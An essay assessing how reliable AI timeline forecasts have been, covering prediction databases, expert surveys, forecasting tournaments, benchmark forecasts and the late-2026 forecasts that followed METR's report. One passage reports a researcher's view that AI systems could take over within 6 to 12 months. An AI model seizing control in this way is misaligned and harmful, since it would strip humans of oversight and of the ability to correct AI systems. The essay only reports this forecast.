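Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, searched the online literature for every AI prediction they could find and collected 257 made between 1950 and 2012. Of these, 95 gave a date for the arrival of AI, by which Armstrong and his colleagues mean a machine with roughly human cognitive ability. They reduced each of the 95 to a single median estimate and compared the estimates.

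The predicted dates varied widely. Even without the predictions beyond 2100, the standard deviation was 26 years, so a typical prediction lay about two decades from the average. Forecasters showed no sign of converging on a date over time. Experts' predictions were spread about as widely as everyone else's, with standard deviations of 26 and 27 years. Similar spreads don't prove similar skill, but most of the experts will have missed by a long way whichever date turns out to be right. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that the predictions looked little better than random guesses.

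More than a third of the forecasters predicted that AI would arrive 15 to 25 years after the time of writing. Experts and non-experts both did this, as did people whose predicted dates had already passed. The data did not support one suggested explanation for early dates, the Maes-Garreau law, which says that people predict AI will come just in time to save them from death. Forecasters may choose twenty years simply because it is soon enough to be interesting and far enough away that nobody will hold them to it.

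An important weakness of the database is that people who publish a date for AI are probably more excited about it than their colleagues. Armstrong and colleagues mention this possibility in a footnote and cite one old poll in its favour. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) gives the results of that poll and a later one. In about 1972, the AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists how long it would take to reach computing with adult human intelligence. None chose five years and 1 per cent chose ten, so Minsky's "three to eight years" was far from the common view. In 2006, 123 people at a conference for the field's fiftieth anniversary estimated when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Only 2 per cent chose 11 to 25 years, roughly the favourite range in the database, while 41 per cent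 chose more than 50 years and another 41 per cent chose "never".

"Every aspect" is a demanding standard, and some of those who chose "never" may have been thinking of emotion or consciousness. Still, the database seems to exaggerate how optimistic the field was. Correcting for this doesn't make the experts look more reliable, because predictions that range from twenty years to never can't offer much guidance about the date.

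### What a passed date shows

Until AGI exists, every prediction of its arrival whose date has passed will have been wrong. This would be true whether AGI were one year away or a thousand, so a long list of failed predictions is little help in judging how far off it is. The spread of the predictions is better evidence that they are unreliable, because dates that differ by decades can't all be right.

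The effect of a passed date on a particular forecaster depends on how confident she was. Suppose Anna gave AGI a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2025 and Ben gave it 10 per cent. We trust them equally at first, in the sense that we think either is equally likely to have the right picture of AI progress. The year 2025 ends without AGI. Anna's picture gave that outcome a probability of 0.5 and Ben's gave it 0.9, so by Bayes' rule:

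P(Anna is right given no AGI) = (0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.25 / 0.70 = 0.36

Trust in Anna falls from 50 to about 36 per cent, and trust in Ben rises to about 64. The change is modest, and someone with good reasons to prefer Anna's picture could still prefer it. If she had given 95 per cent instead, trust in her would fall to 5 per cent. Simon and Minsky gave no probabilities, but their wording suggests something closer to 95 per cent than to 50, so their failed predictions should count heavily against whatever picture of AI they had.

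Repeated misses can reduce trust further. If Anna made three such forecasts about separate events, Ben disagreed each time as before, and all three forecasts failed, trust in her would fall to about 15 per cent. But successive forecasts of AGI's arrival aren't about separate events. A forecaster who was too optimistic about one obstacle in 2015 may still be wrong about the same obstacle in 2020, in which case the second miss is weaker evidence against the forecaster than the first.

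### Surveys of AI researchers

Surveys partly address the selection problem because they reach people who would never publish a date of their own. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom sent a questionnaire to about 550 people and got 170 replies. They used "high-level machine intelligence" in its weaker sense, an AI that matches a typical worker in most professions. They asked respondents for the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of such AI existing, assuming science continued without major disruption. The median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075.

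The 2022 date has passed, but this is little evidence against the respondents, who gave only a 10 per cent chance of arrival by then. The sample is a more serious problem. People who had attended conferences on AGI supplied 72 of the 170 answers, and 65 per cent of those invited from this group replied, compared with 10 per cent of a Greek association of AI researchers. The AGI group's median date for a 50 per cent chance was 2040, while the median among the most-cited AI authors was 2050. The medians also exclude anyone who answered "never", as 28 people did when asked for the 90 per cent date.

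This survey is one of the few that asked about superintelligence directly. Respondents assumed that high-level machine intelligence existed and estimated the chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within the following 30 years. The median answer was 75 per cent overall, 90 per cent among the AGI conference group and 50 per cent among the most-cited authors.

The research group AI Impacts has run a much larger survey four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stein-Perlman, Salvatier and colleagues, 2025) reports on the 2023 round, which had responses from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Grace and colleagues compared response rates across different groups of researchers and found that most were similar.

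The main question was when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This is a much harder standard than Müller and Bostrom's "most human professions", and the blogger Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, points out that it covers physical tasks as well as intellectual ones. AI Impacts told respondents to "Think feasibility, not adoption" and to ignore tasks where being human is an advantage, such as serving on a jury. Half of the respondents gave years for fixed probabilities, and the rest gave probabilities for fixed numbers of years. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each of the 1,714 answers and averaged the curves.

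A separate question covered the full automation of labour, meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The table gives the years in which the combined forecasts reached a 50 per cent probability.

| Survey round | Every task | Full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | about 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The 69-year gap in the 2023 round is hard to explain. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task better than people should be able to do every occupation too. Sarma and colleagues attribute the gap to full automation requiring economic deployment as well as capability, but both questions were about feasibility, so this can't be the whole explanation. Perhaps people think of ordinary tasks when asked about tasks, but of the last job to be automated when asked about occupations. Whatever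 the reason, respondents don't seem to have had a settled belief about the date.

AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* combines the answers to the two questions into one estimate. It notes that people have quoted the task figure far more often than the occupation figure, which makes researchers as a group sound more confident of early arrival than they were. In the combined estimate, the median expert gives a 20 per cent chance of arrival by 2048 and 80 per cent by 2103. But a quarter of the experts put the chance by 2048 at 1 per cent or less, and another quarter put it at 60 per cent or more.

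The predicted dates have also changed oddly over time. The date by which AI could do every task moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by thirteen in the year after ChatGPT's release. The date for full automation moved 28 years later between 2016 and 2022, then 48 years earlier. Sarma and colleagues report that the framing of a question can shift the answer by ten to fifteen years, about as much as a year of surprising progress did. They give more weight to the general direction, because surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates. These methods are only partly independent, since everyone who used them had seen the same new chatbots.

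### Forecasts in the autumn of 2026

A report by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, set off a round of new forecasts in November 2026. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as before, though it would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, took this to mean that the use of AI alone had made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

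They now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow progress. With AI at roughly this level, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. Such AI would fall slightly short of superintelligence, which must exceed the best humans by a wide margin.

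The group has changed its forecasts several times. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) gave 2027 as the most likely year for AGI, though the group's median dates were somewhat later. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) forecast the arrival of an "automated coder", AI that a company would keep even if it meant laying off all its human software engineers. Within three months, Daniel Kokotajlo's median for this moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August he gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029, and by November the whole group expected one in 2027. It is reasonable to change a forecast when new evidence comes in, but if one report can bring a forecast forward by a year or more, the next might push it back by as much.

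The METR estimate was also unlikely under the group's own model. Less than three months earlier, even the model's most aggressive version had given less than a 4 per cent chance of such a speed-up by November 2026. Lifland and colleagues looked for the mistake but reached no strong conclusion. They then kept the model, discarded the simulated futures that didn't match METR's estimate, and got a median of February 2027 for the superhuman researcher. This treats the surprise as evidence that the world is on one of the model's faster paths, but it might equally be evidence that the model is wrong. Their simpler extrapolations give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Several of these depend on figures from Anthropic or on METR's report about the company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

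In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) rejects the conclusion that others drew from METR's report on how fast AI is automating AI research, despite having largely confirmed its findings in an earlier post. People who expect superintelligence to take a long time usually accept that AI research could be automated quickly, but think that obstacles such as the difficulty of collecting data will delay progress in other fields. METR's report has no evidence on that point, so it gives them no reason to change their minds. Tadepalli also suspects that part of the acceleration came from Anthropic's growing supply of computing power for experiments, rather than from AI doing the research.

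Others fall in between. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50 per cent, "but not so far under". Mowshowitz thinks some people are overreacting, and notes that small differences in the rate of acceleration produce very different dates. He also reports that Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. A takeover is a different event from the arrival of superintelligence, and Mowshowitz lists several other events that people mean by their "timelines", including the point at which humans can no longer change the outcome.

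In *'I was seriously wrong'*, published in the defence press on 19 November, Croxton (2026) reported that experts say superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as the following year. "May" could mean a 5 per cent chance or a 50 per cent one, and no outcome would show the prediction to be wrong.

A year earlier, in 2025, the AI Futures Project surveyed a wider group of forecasters, who gave a later date, though for a different milestone. Their median date for AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task was 2030, according to the project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. That is 17 years earlier than the 2047 date given by researchers surveyed in 2023, whose question also covered physical tasks.

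The dates in some well-known predictions have passed or soon will. Elon Musk predicted that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The website *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026) marks this as missed. Amodei said "powerful AI" could come as early as 2026 but could also take much longer, so he won't have been wrong if 2026 ends without it. He gave no probability, so nobody can work out how much that would count against his view.

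### Why experts do badly at this task

Armstrong and colleagues draw on research into expert judgement in many fields, which found that experts' performance depends more on the nature of the task than on anything else. The psychologist James Shanteau listed the conditions under which experts tend to do well or badly. The table uses some of them to compare a weather forecaster, who works under good conditions, with someone predicting the date of AGI.

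| Experts do better when | Tomorrow's rain | The date of AGI |
|---|---|---|
| They get feedback | Within a day | Perhaps after decades |
| The task repeats | Every evening | AGI arrives at most once |
| They agree on what they are looking at | Yes | Definitions differ |
| They can analyse the problem objectively | Yes, with measurements and physical models | Only in part |
| People expect some errors | Yes | Yes |

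According to Armstrong and colleagues, tolerance of errors is the only condition on Shanteau's list that clearly favours AI forecasters. The lack of feedback probably harms their forecasts most. Armstrong and colleagues cite work by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein that found expert performance drops sharply when feedback is slow or missing. AI researchers get quick feedback on their experiments and may become very good at judging which ones will work. But they get none on their predicted dates for AGI, so twenty years in the field may not make them better at forecasting when it will arrive.

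One remedy is to break the problem into parts that are easier to judge and use a simple model to make the prediction. The AI Futures Project does this, and its model produced a definite prediction about the speed-up that could turn out wrong within months. That is an improvement on Simon's prediction, which took twenty years to test. But this method doesn't help much if nobody knows how the parts fit together.

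Armstrong and colleagues also distinguish between "grind" and "insight". Grind means applying work and money to a problem that they will surely solve eventually. Its results are fairly predictable. Moore's law is perhaps the best example, because the efforts of thousands of engineers averaged out to a steady trend. Insight means finding a new and unexpected idea, and nobody knows how long that will take.

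Their example of a problem that needs insight was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that Bernhard Riemann published in 1859. It was still unsolved in 2014, and they asked how anyone would predict when it would be solved. They argued that if building AI was as hard as that, forecasts of its arrival would need much wider margins of error. A proof came in November 2026, with the use of AI.

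The proof supports their point about dates, since nobody in 2014 had a method that would have predicted 2026. It also complicates the distinction between grind and insight. Companies built the AI systems of 2026 largely by adding computing power, data and training, and these systems can now help to produce ideas that mathematicians had failed to find for 167 years. If enough grind can produce insight, progress on problems that need new ideas may become more predictable. But even someone who knew in 2014 how much computing power there would be in 2026 couldn't have said whether it would be enough for the Riemann hypothesis. The same is true of superintelligence, because nobody knows how many new ideas it needs or how hard they are to find.

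Current forecasters also disagree partly about what kind of work remains. Amodei expects powerful AI to resemble today's language models, so on his view the rest may be mostly steady improvement of known methods. Sutskever thinks an important principle is missing, and he gives a suitably wide range of 5 to 20 years. If he is right, forecasts that extend current trends to a particular month are far too precise.

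### Incentives and forecasts that change their own outcome

By April 2025 the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years, as Kokotajlo and colleagues pointed out. A company that says it is close to AGI will find it easier to raise money and hire talented people. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict.

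Sceptics and campaigners can have incentives too. A researcher who has spent a career on other methods has something to lose if language models lead to AGI, and a group that wants a pause in AI development benefits from a sense of urgency. An incentive is a reason to give someone's claim less weight, but it doesn't show that the claim is false.

The usual defence of company forecasts is that insiders see systems the public doesn't. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly keep systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. If they are right, outsiders who judge progress by public products will be relying on old information.

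Many insiders seem to believe what their companies say. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. The signatories asked the US government to support work on the tools needed to deliberately slow development. They probably weren't just trying to advertise their employers' products, since they were asking for a means to slow those employers, although the statement does make their work sound very important. They gave no date, and "could be close" is as hard to refute as "may arrive".

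Some evidence suggests that company leaders' inside knowledge has outweighed their incentive to exaggerate, at least over short periods. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that these leaders had been only slightly too optimistic over the previous 18 months, while most other forecasters had underestimated progress. His rule of thumb is that what a leader promises in six months will take six to eighteen months. But the leaders may already have seen early versions of what they were predicting, and that helps much less in predicting superintelligence, which nobody has built.

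Forecasts can also affect what they predict. If investors believe that AGI is near, they will pay for more chips and data centres, which may bring it nearer. Sarma and colleagues treat capital investment as a useful signal because investors have their own money at stake. But investors also read forecasts. If they invest because forecasters expect AGI soon, and forecasters then cite that investment as evidence, the forecasters count their own belief twice.

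An alarming forecast can help prevent what it predicts. Lifland and colleagues want companies to pause or substantially slow the development of the most advanced AI, and they would be delighted if their forecast for 2027 led to that. Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a recent survey favoured slowing or stopping such development. If companies do pause and 2027 ends without a superhuman AI researcher, the forecast won't have failed, because it assumed no deliberate slowdown, but nobody will be able to tell whether it would have been right without one.

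A forecaster can reduce this problem by also giving the chance of a pause. Suppose she thinks a superhuman AI researcher is 70 per cent likely in 2027 without a pause and 10 per cent likely with one, and gives a pause a 30 per cent chance. Her overall forecast is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 52 per cent. Other people can score that forecast whether or not the companies pause.

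## How well have forecasters predicted AI progress since 2022?

Nobody can score forecasts about superintelligence yet, but forecasts about next year's AI can be checked fairly soon. Several organisations have collected many of these short-term forecasts since 2022. Most forecasters underestimated progress, especially in mathematics.

### The 2022 tournament

Between June and October 2022, shortly before ChatGPT's release, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a contest to forecast threats to humanity such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. According to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 people took part. Some were experts on one of the threats, and others were superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate probability forecasts, mostly on short-term questions about world events.

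The tournament had 172 questions, of which 38 had resolved by mid-2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the average probability that each group put on what happened in four questions about AI. Three concerned benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). The fourth concerned the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, where AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

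| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better than the superforecasters on AI, but the two groups were almost equally accurate across all resolved questions. The gap between the best and worst groups was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. The experts' optimism may have made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on other topics. For 2024, the experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air, and the experts were again further off.

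Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about quantities that change slowly, or about unlikely events that didn't happen. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not beat the rule that continued the current trend.

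### The AI Digest survey

A more optimistic group predicted AI progress better two years later. AI Digest, a website that publishes AI explainers, surveyed 421 people from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, according to its *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025). Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, later analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. Nearly three-quarters of the respondents said they had some professional or academic experience in AI. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so the group was far more optimistic than AI researchers in general.

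| Measure | At the time of the survey | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research tasks (human expert baseline = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing real software problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: professional hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
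| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The FrontierMath forecast looks almost perfect, but partly because of luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 24 per cent. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* reports that this score was already above the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who had answered before the announcement. Their forecasts turned out to be roughly 30 points too low, while those made afterwards were about 10 points too high, so the errors partly cancelled in the combined median.

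Cybench was the clearest miss among the benchmarks. Based on respondents' stated reasons, Epoch AI thinks some failed to extend the existing trend, while others expected companies to avoid reporting high scores because a model good at hacking would attract scrutiny. The revenue forecast started from a figure several months old, but this explains only part of the error. Many respondents seem to have expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and tripling the correct starting figure of $6.4 billion would have given about $19 billion, still far below the result.

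The forecasts were too high on one social question. The median respondent expected 2 per cent of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6 per cent did.

Respondents could also give a range that they were 80 per cent sure would contain the result. Across the five benchmarks, revenue and public concern, an average of 77 per cent of these ranges contained the result, although only 58 per cent did for revenue. The average is good for year-ahead forecasts in a fast-moving field, but seven outcomes from a single year can't establish that anyone is well calibrated. One more surprise like Cybench would have changed the average noticeably.

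### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger project that the Forecasting Research Institute began in June 2025. The institute surveys 339 experts each month, including highly cited AI scientists, economists, staff of AI companies and policy specialists, and asks superforecasters and members of the public the same questions. Experts and superforecasters mostly agreed, but where they differed, the experts tended to expect more progress.

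The median expert expected AI to score 75 per cent on the main part of FrontierMath by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50 per cent. The best score reached 94 per cent by September 2026, according to Todd.

Late in 2025 the panel forecast scores on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent soon after the survey closed. A reader commented under the post that the test had only 15 hard problems, so the model had solved five. The four best earlier models had solved one each, and three different problems between them. With so few problems, a small improvement can make a forecast look badly wrong. Still, Todd puts the best score at the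 end of 2025 at 53 per cent, so models had passed the experts' 2030 forecast within weeks.

In a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, the panel forecast METR's "time horizon", the length of software task that an AI can complete 80 per cent of the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The time horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and superforecasters expected 3.5. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR reported a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

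The panel's views of the more distant future had changed less. In 2025 and 2026, participants rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where electricity ranks at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Among people who answered both times, the average expected level rose by 0.2 for experts and 0.39 for superforecasters. A person who never thought a benchmark measured AI's importance can reasonably be surprised by the result and keep much the same view of that importance.

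One of the panel's best-known results, reported by Murphy and colleagues, is a figure of 23 per cent for a "rapid" scenario by 2030, the one closest to what company leaders predict. Panel members were estimating what share of the panel would choose that scenario as the best description of 2030, and the figure is easy to misread as the scenario's probability. A forecaster who is certain that 23 per cent of the panel will choose "rapid" and the rest something slower would answer 23 per cent, even though she is sure that most of the panel will reject the scenario. The institute at first presented the answers as probabilities of the scenarios, and readers commenting on its *Introducing LEAP* thanked it for correcting this.

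### Who was too slow and who was too fast

In Todd's scoring, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd was on the panel himself and included his own forecasts. In August 2025 he predicted a score of 32 per cent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, more than most of the panel expected, but the score passed 32 per cent before the end of 2025. For three of his formal forecasts, the result fell within the range he gave, and two predicted much slower progress than occurred.

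Superforecasters also underestimated revenue. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026) reports that the total had reached $105 billion by August. Todd's forecast of $225 billion may prove too high. He and most other forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output, so their errors were mainly about AI capabilities and revenue.

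People who make bold public predictions more often err in the other direction, by expecting progress too soon. Sam Altman predicted that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, and Amodei predicted that AI would write 90 per cent of code by then. The site AI Forecast Ledger marks both predictions as missed. Only one of the five predictions it had settled by September 2026 came true, but it picks "the loudest" predictions, so these five are weak evidence about company leaders in general. The scenario *AI 2027* also predicted somewhat faster progress than occurred. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), by the same team, estimates that events moved about 70 to 90 per cent as fast as in the scenario.

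The annual State of AI Report (2026) has graded 69 of its own one-year predictions since 2018. It counts 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong, and says that most of the wrong ones had the wrong timing rather than the wrong direction. For example, a 2023 prediction that a group would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model failed within the year but came true later. The report favors predictions of unusual events over safe ones, so its predictions are more likely to be early than those of people answering set survey questions.

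### The missed forecasts in mathematics

In December 2024 AI Impacts asked more than 1,000 AI researchers when AI would solve an unsolved mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven that the Clay Mathematics Institute selected in 2000. Todd reports that their median answer was about 2054. AI solved one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations for fluid flow, in September 2026, less than two years after the survey and about 28 years earlier than the median forecast. The Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven, followed in November. *AIM 2027 Vision for the Netherlands* (Brune and van Erven, 2026), a draft plan for Dutch mathematics, lists both among the long-standing problems that people have resolved with substantial help from AI.

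Other groups also expected progress to be slower than it was. In 2025 the median expert on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. A quarter of the experts said more than 81 per cent and another quarter less than 30. Todd gave a 7 per cent chance by the end of 2027. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that even in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5 per cent chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year. Todd names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few who foresaw the progress in mathematics. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI hype, had called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

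Todd thought there might be a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas. But by October 2026, the MIT mathematicians Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) had written in *Mathematics of the Future* that language models produce a decent research result within an hour, with little or no human help.

Some of the low probabilities, however, mostly reflected the rules for resolving the question. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the superforecaster Dan Mayland explains why he gave only 2 per cent for 2027. The panel counts a Millennium problem as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute says so, and the institute waits at least two years after publication, so a proof published in the autumn of 2026 can't count before the autumn of 2028. Mayland's 2 per cent will therefore probably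 score very well, even though AI solved two of the problems before his deadline.

Mayland's forecasts for later years are better evidence of what he thought AI could do. He gave 40 per cent for 2030, about twice the median of either the experts or the superforecasters, and 80 per cent for 2040. The biggest influence on him was a statement by Hassabis in early 2025 that Google DeepMind might be a year and a half from solving a Millennium problem. He took it fairly seriously rather than dismissing it as hype, which brought his forecasts closer to what happened.

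Strict rules also affect forecasts for *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), a question on the public forecasting site Metaculus. For a solution to count, the AI must work independently and a peer-reviewed journal must publish the result. The median forecast was December 2035, but only 17 people had contributed to it.

### Why small gains mislead

Todd thinks he misjudged early progress partly because he measured gains in benchmark scores in percentage points. He writes that if progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2 to 4 per cent is as big a step as a rise from 10 to 20 per cent. He had treated it more like a rise from 10 to 12 per cent.

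Scores can't double once they pass 50 per cent, so the point is easier to see with odds, the share of problems solved divided by the share not solved. A score of 2 per cent means odds of 2 to 98, or about 0.02, and a score of 50 per cent means odds of 1. Suppose a benchmark's odds quadruple every six months, and a forecaster draws a straight line through the first two scores.

| Month | Odds | Actual score | Straight-line forecast |
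|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 2% | 2% |
| 6 | 0.08 | 8% | 8% |
| 12 | 0.33 | 25% | 13% |
| 18 | 1.3 | 57% | 19% |
| 24 | 5.2 | 84% | 24% |
| 30 | 21 | 95% | 30% |

The odds grow at the same rate throughout, but the score rises by about 6 points in the first six months and by 32 points between months 12 and 18. The straight line ends 65 points too low, even though it looks cautious.

Extrapolating the odds of a correct answer, instead of the percentage score, would have helped with FrontierMath, up to a point. The best score rose from 2 per cent in late 2024 to about 41 per cent at the end of 2025, a 34-fold increase in the odds. Nine more months at that rate would give 91 per cent, close to the 94 per cent that AI reached in September 2026, while a straight line would give 70 per cent. But a large part of the increase came at the very start of the period, when o3 was announced with a score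 of 24 per cent. Someone who measured the trend from that score would have predicted only about 55 per cent for September 2026, even using odds.

So forecasters who use the right scale still have to judge how fast the trend is. Todd says it was unclear in early 2025 whether the faster progress seen since 2024 would last, and that many of his forecasts fell halfway between the fast trend and the slower one before it. Forecasters who expect a steep climb can also overestimate progress. Some respondents to the AI Digest survey argued that benchmark scores usually rise quickly once they reach the middle of the range, and the group overestimated the SWE-bench Verified score by seven points.

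### Is AI unusually hard to forecast?

Alexander calls AI a "forecasting anomaly", a field where techniques that work well elsewhere seem to fail. He adds that some experts see no problem. One possible argument for their view is that forecasters have been surprised only a few times, and that these surprises were correlated.

How badly the superforecasters did in the 2022 tournament depends on how correlated the four AI outcomes were. If the outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, which would reflect very badly on them. But the outcomes had a common cause, because language models improved faster than people expected and this raised all the scores together. If the outcomes were as closely linked as possible, the chance of all four would equal that of the least likely one, the Olympiad gold, at 2.3 per cent,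 or about 1 in 43. Professional forecasters will sometimes be surprised by an event that unlikely. The true chance is presumably somewhere between these figures.

Forecasters kept underestimating progress even after they knew about the earlier surprises, which is harder to explain. An analysis published by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, found that forecasters in an earlier Metaculus tournament had also underestimated progress on benchmarks, though they overestimated growth in computing power. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament and the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel then repeated the error on benchmarks. If forecasters had fully corrected for each surprise, later groups should have overestimated progress about as often as they underestimated it. The AI Digest respondents came closest to this, but they were already unusually optimistic about AI. Bad luck is therefore a weak explanation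 of the whole record, though a single long acceleration could account for many of the misses since 2024.

### Short-run accuracy and long-run beliefs

The tournament's most relevant result for superintelligence is that participants who feared a catastrophe and those who thought one very unlikely were about equally good at short-run forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute compared each participant's accuracy on the resolved questions with the probabilities they gave to various catastrophes by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

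Epoch AI similarly found that respondents to the AI Digest survey who expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030 predicted the 2025 benchmark results about as well as those who expected this later. The second group did slightly better, but a difference that large would arise by chance about 39 per cent of the time if the groups were equally skilled.

A good short-run record is therefore a poor reason to adopt someone's view of superintelligence, whether that person is a superforecaster who thinks the danger is small or an AI enthusiast who predicted last year's benchmarks. Other people with equally good records believe the opposite.

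But the result doesn't show that forecasting skill is useless for long-run questions. The participants had similar accuracy scores, which makes a correlation harder to detect. With 169 people, a correlation has to be about 0.15 to be statistically significant, and luck in a score based on only 38 questions can hide a modest real correlation. The score also included questions about hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons, so accuracy on the AI questions alone might be more informative. And the institute could only compare accuracy with what people believed about 2100, since nobody knows yet which of those beliefs are right.

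A forecaster's record is most useful for judging their forecasts on similar questions. If someone forecast FrontierMath well in 2025, that is a good reason to trust them more about a similar benchmark in 2027, but a weaker reason to trust them about how governments will respond to AI. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that people with excellent records on AI capabilities have done much worse on politics and culture, which increasingly shape what happens. None of these surveys has scored a forecast about AI self-awareness, so there is no record to consult on that question.

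The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030. One is whether Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 per cent chance and domain experts 9 per cent. If he has, that will be strong evidence for the experts' view of AI progress, since they thought it nine times as likely as the superforecasters did. The result will hardly distinguish the groups if he hasn't, because both expected that.

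## How have earlier predictions about the nature of AI turned out?

Some predictions about what AI would be like are now old enough to judge. They are harder to score than benchmark forecasts because most don't include a number, and someone, often the forecaster, has to decide what counts as success.

### Dreyfus on the limits of digital computers

In the 1960s RAND hired the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus to evaluate its AI research. According to Brey (2001), he concluded that the researchers were on completely the wrong track. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) compared them to alchemists, who distilled mercury from what looked like dirt and then spent centuries failing to turn lead into gold. He saw the same early success and later stagnation in game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition. Simon had predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world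 chess champion within ten years, but in 1960 the program he had written with two colleagues lost to a ten-year-old novice.

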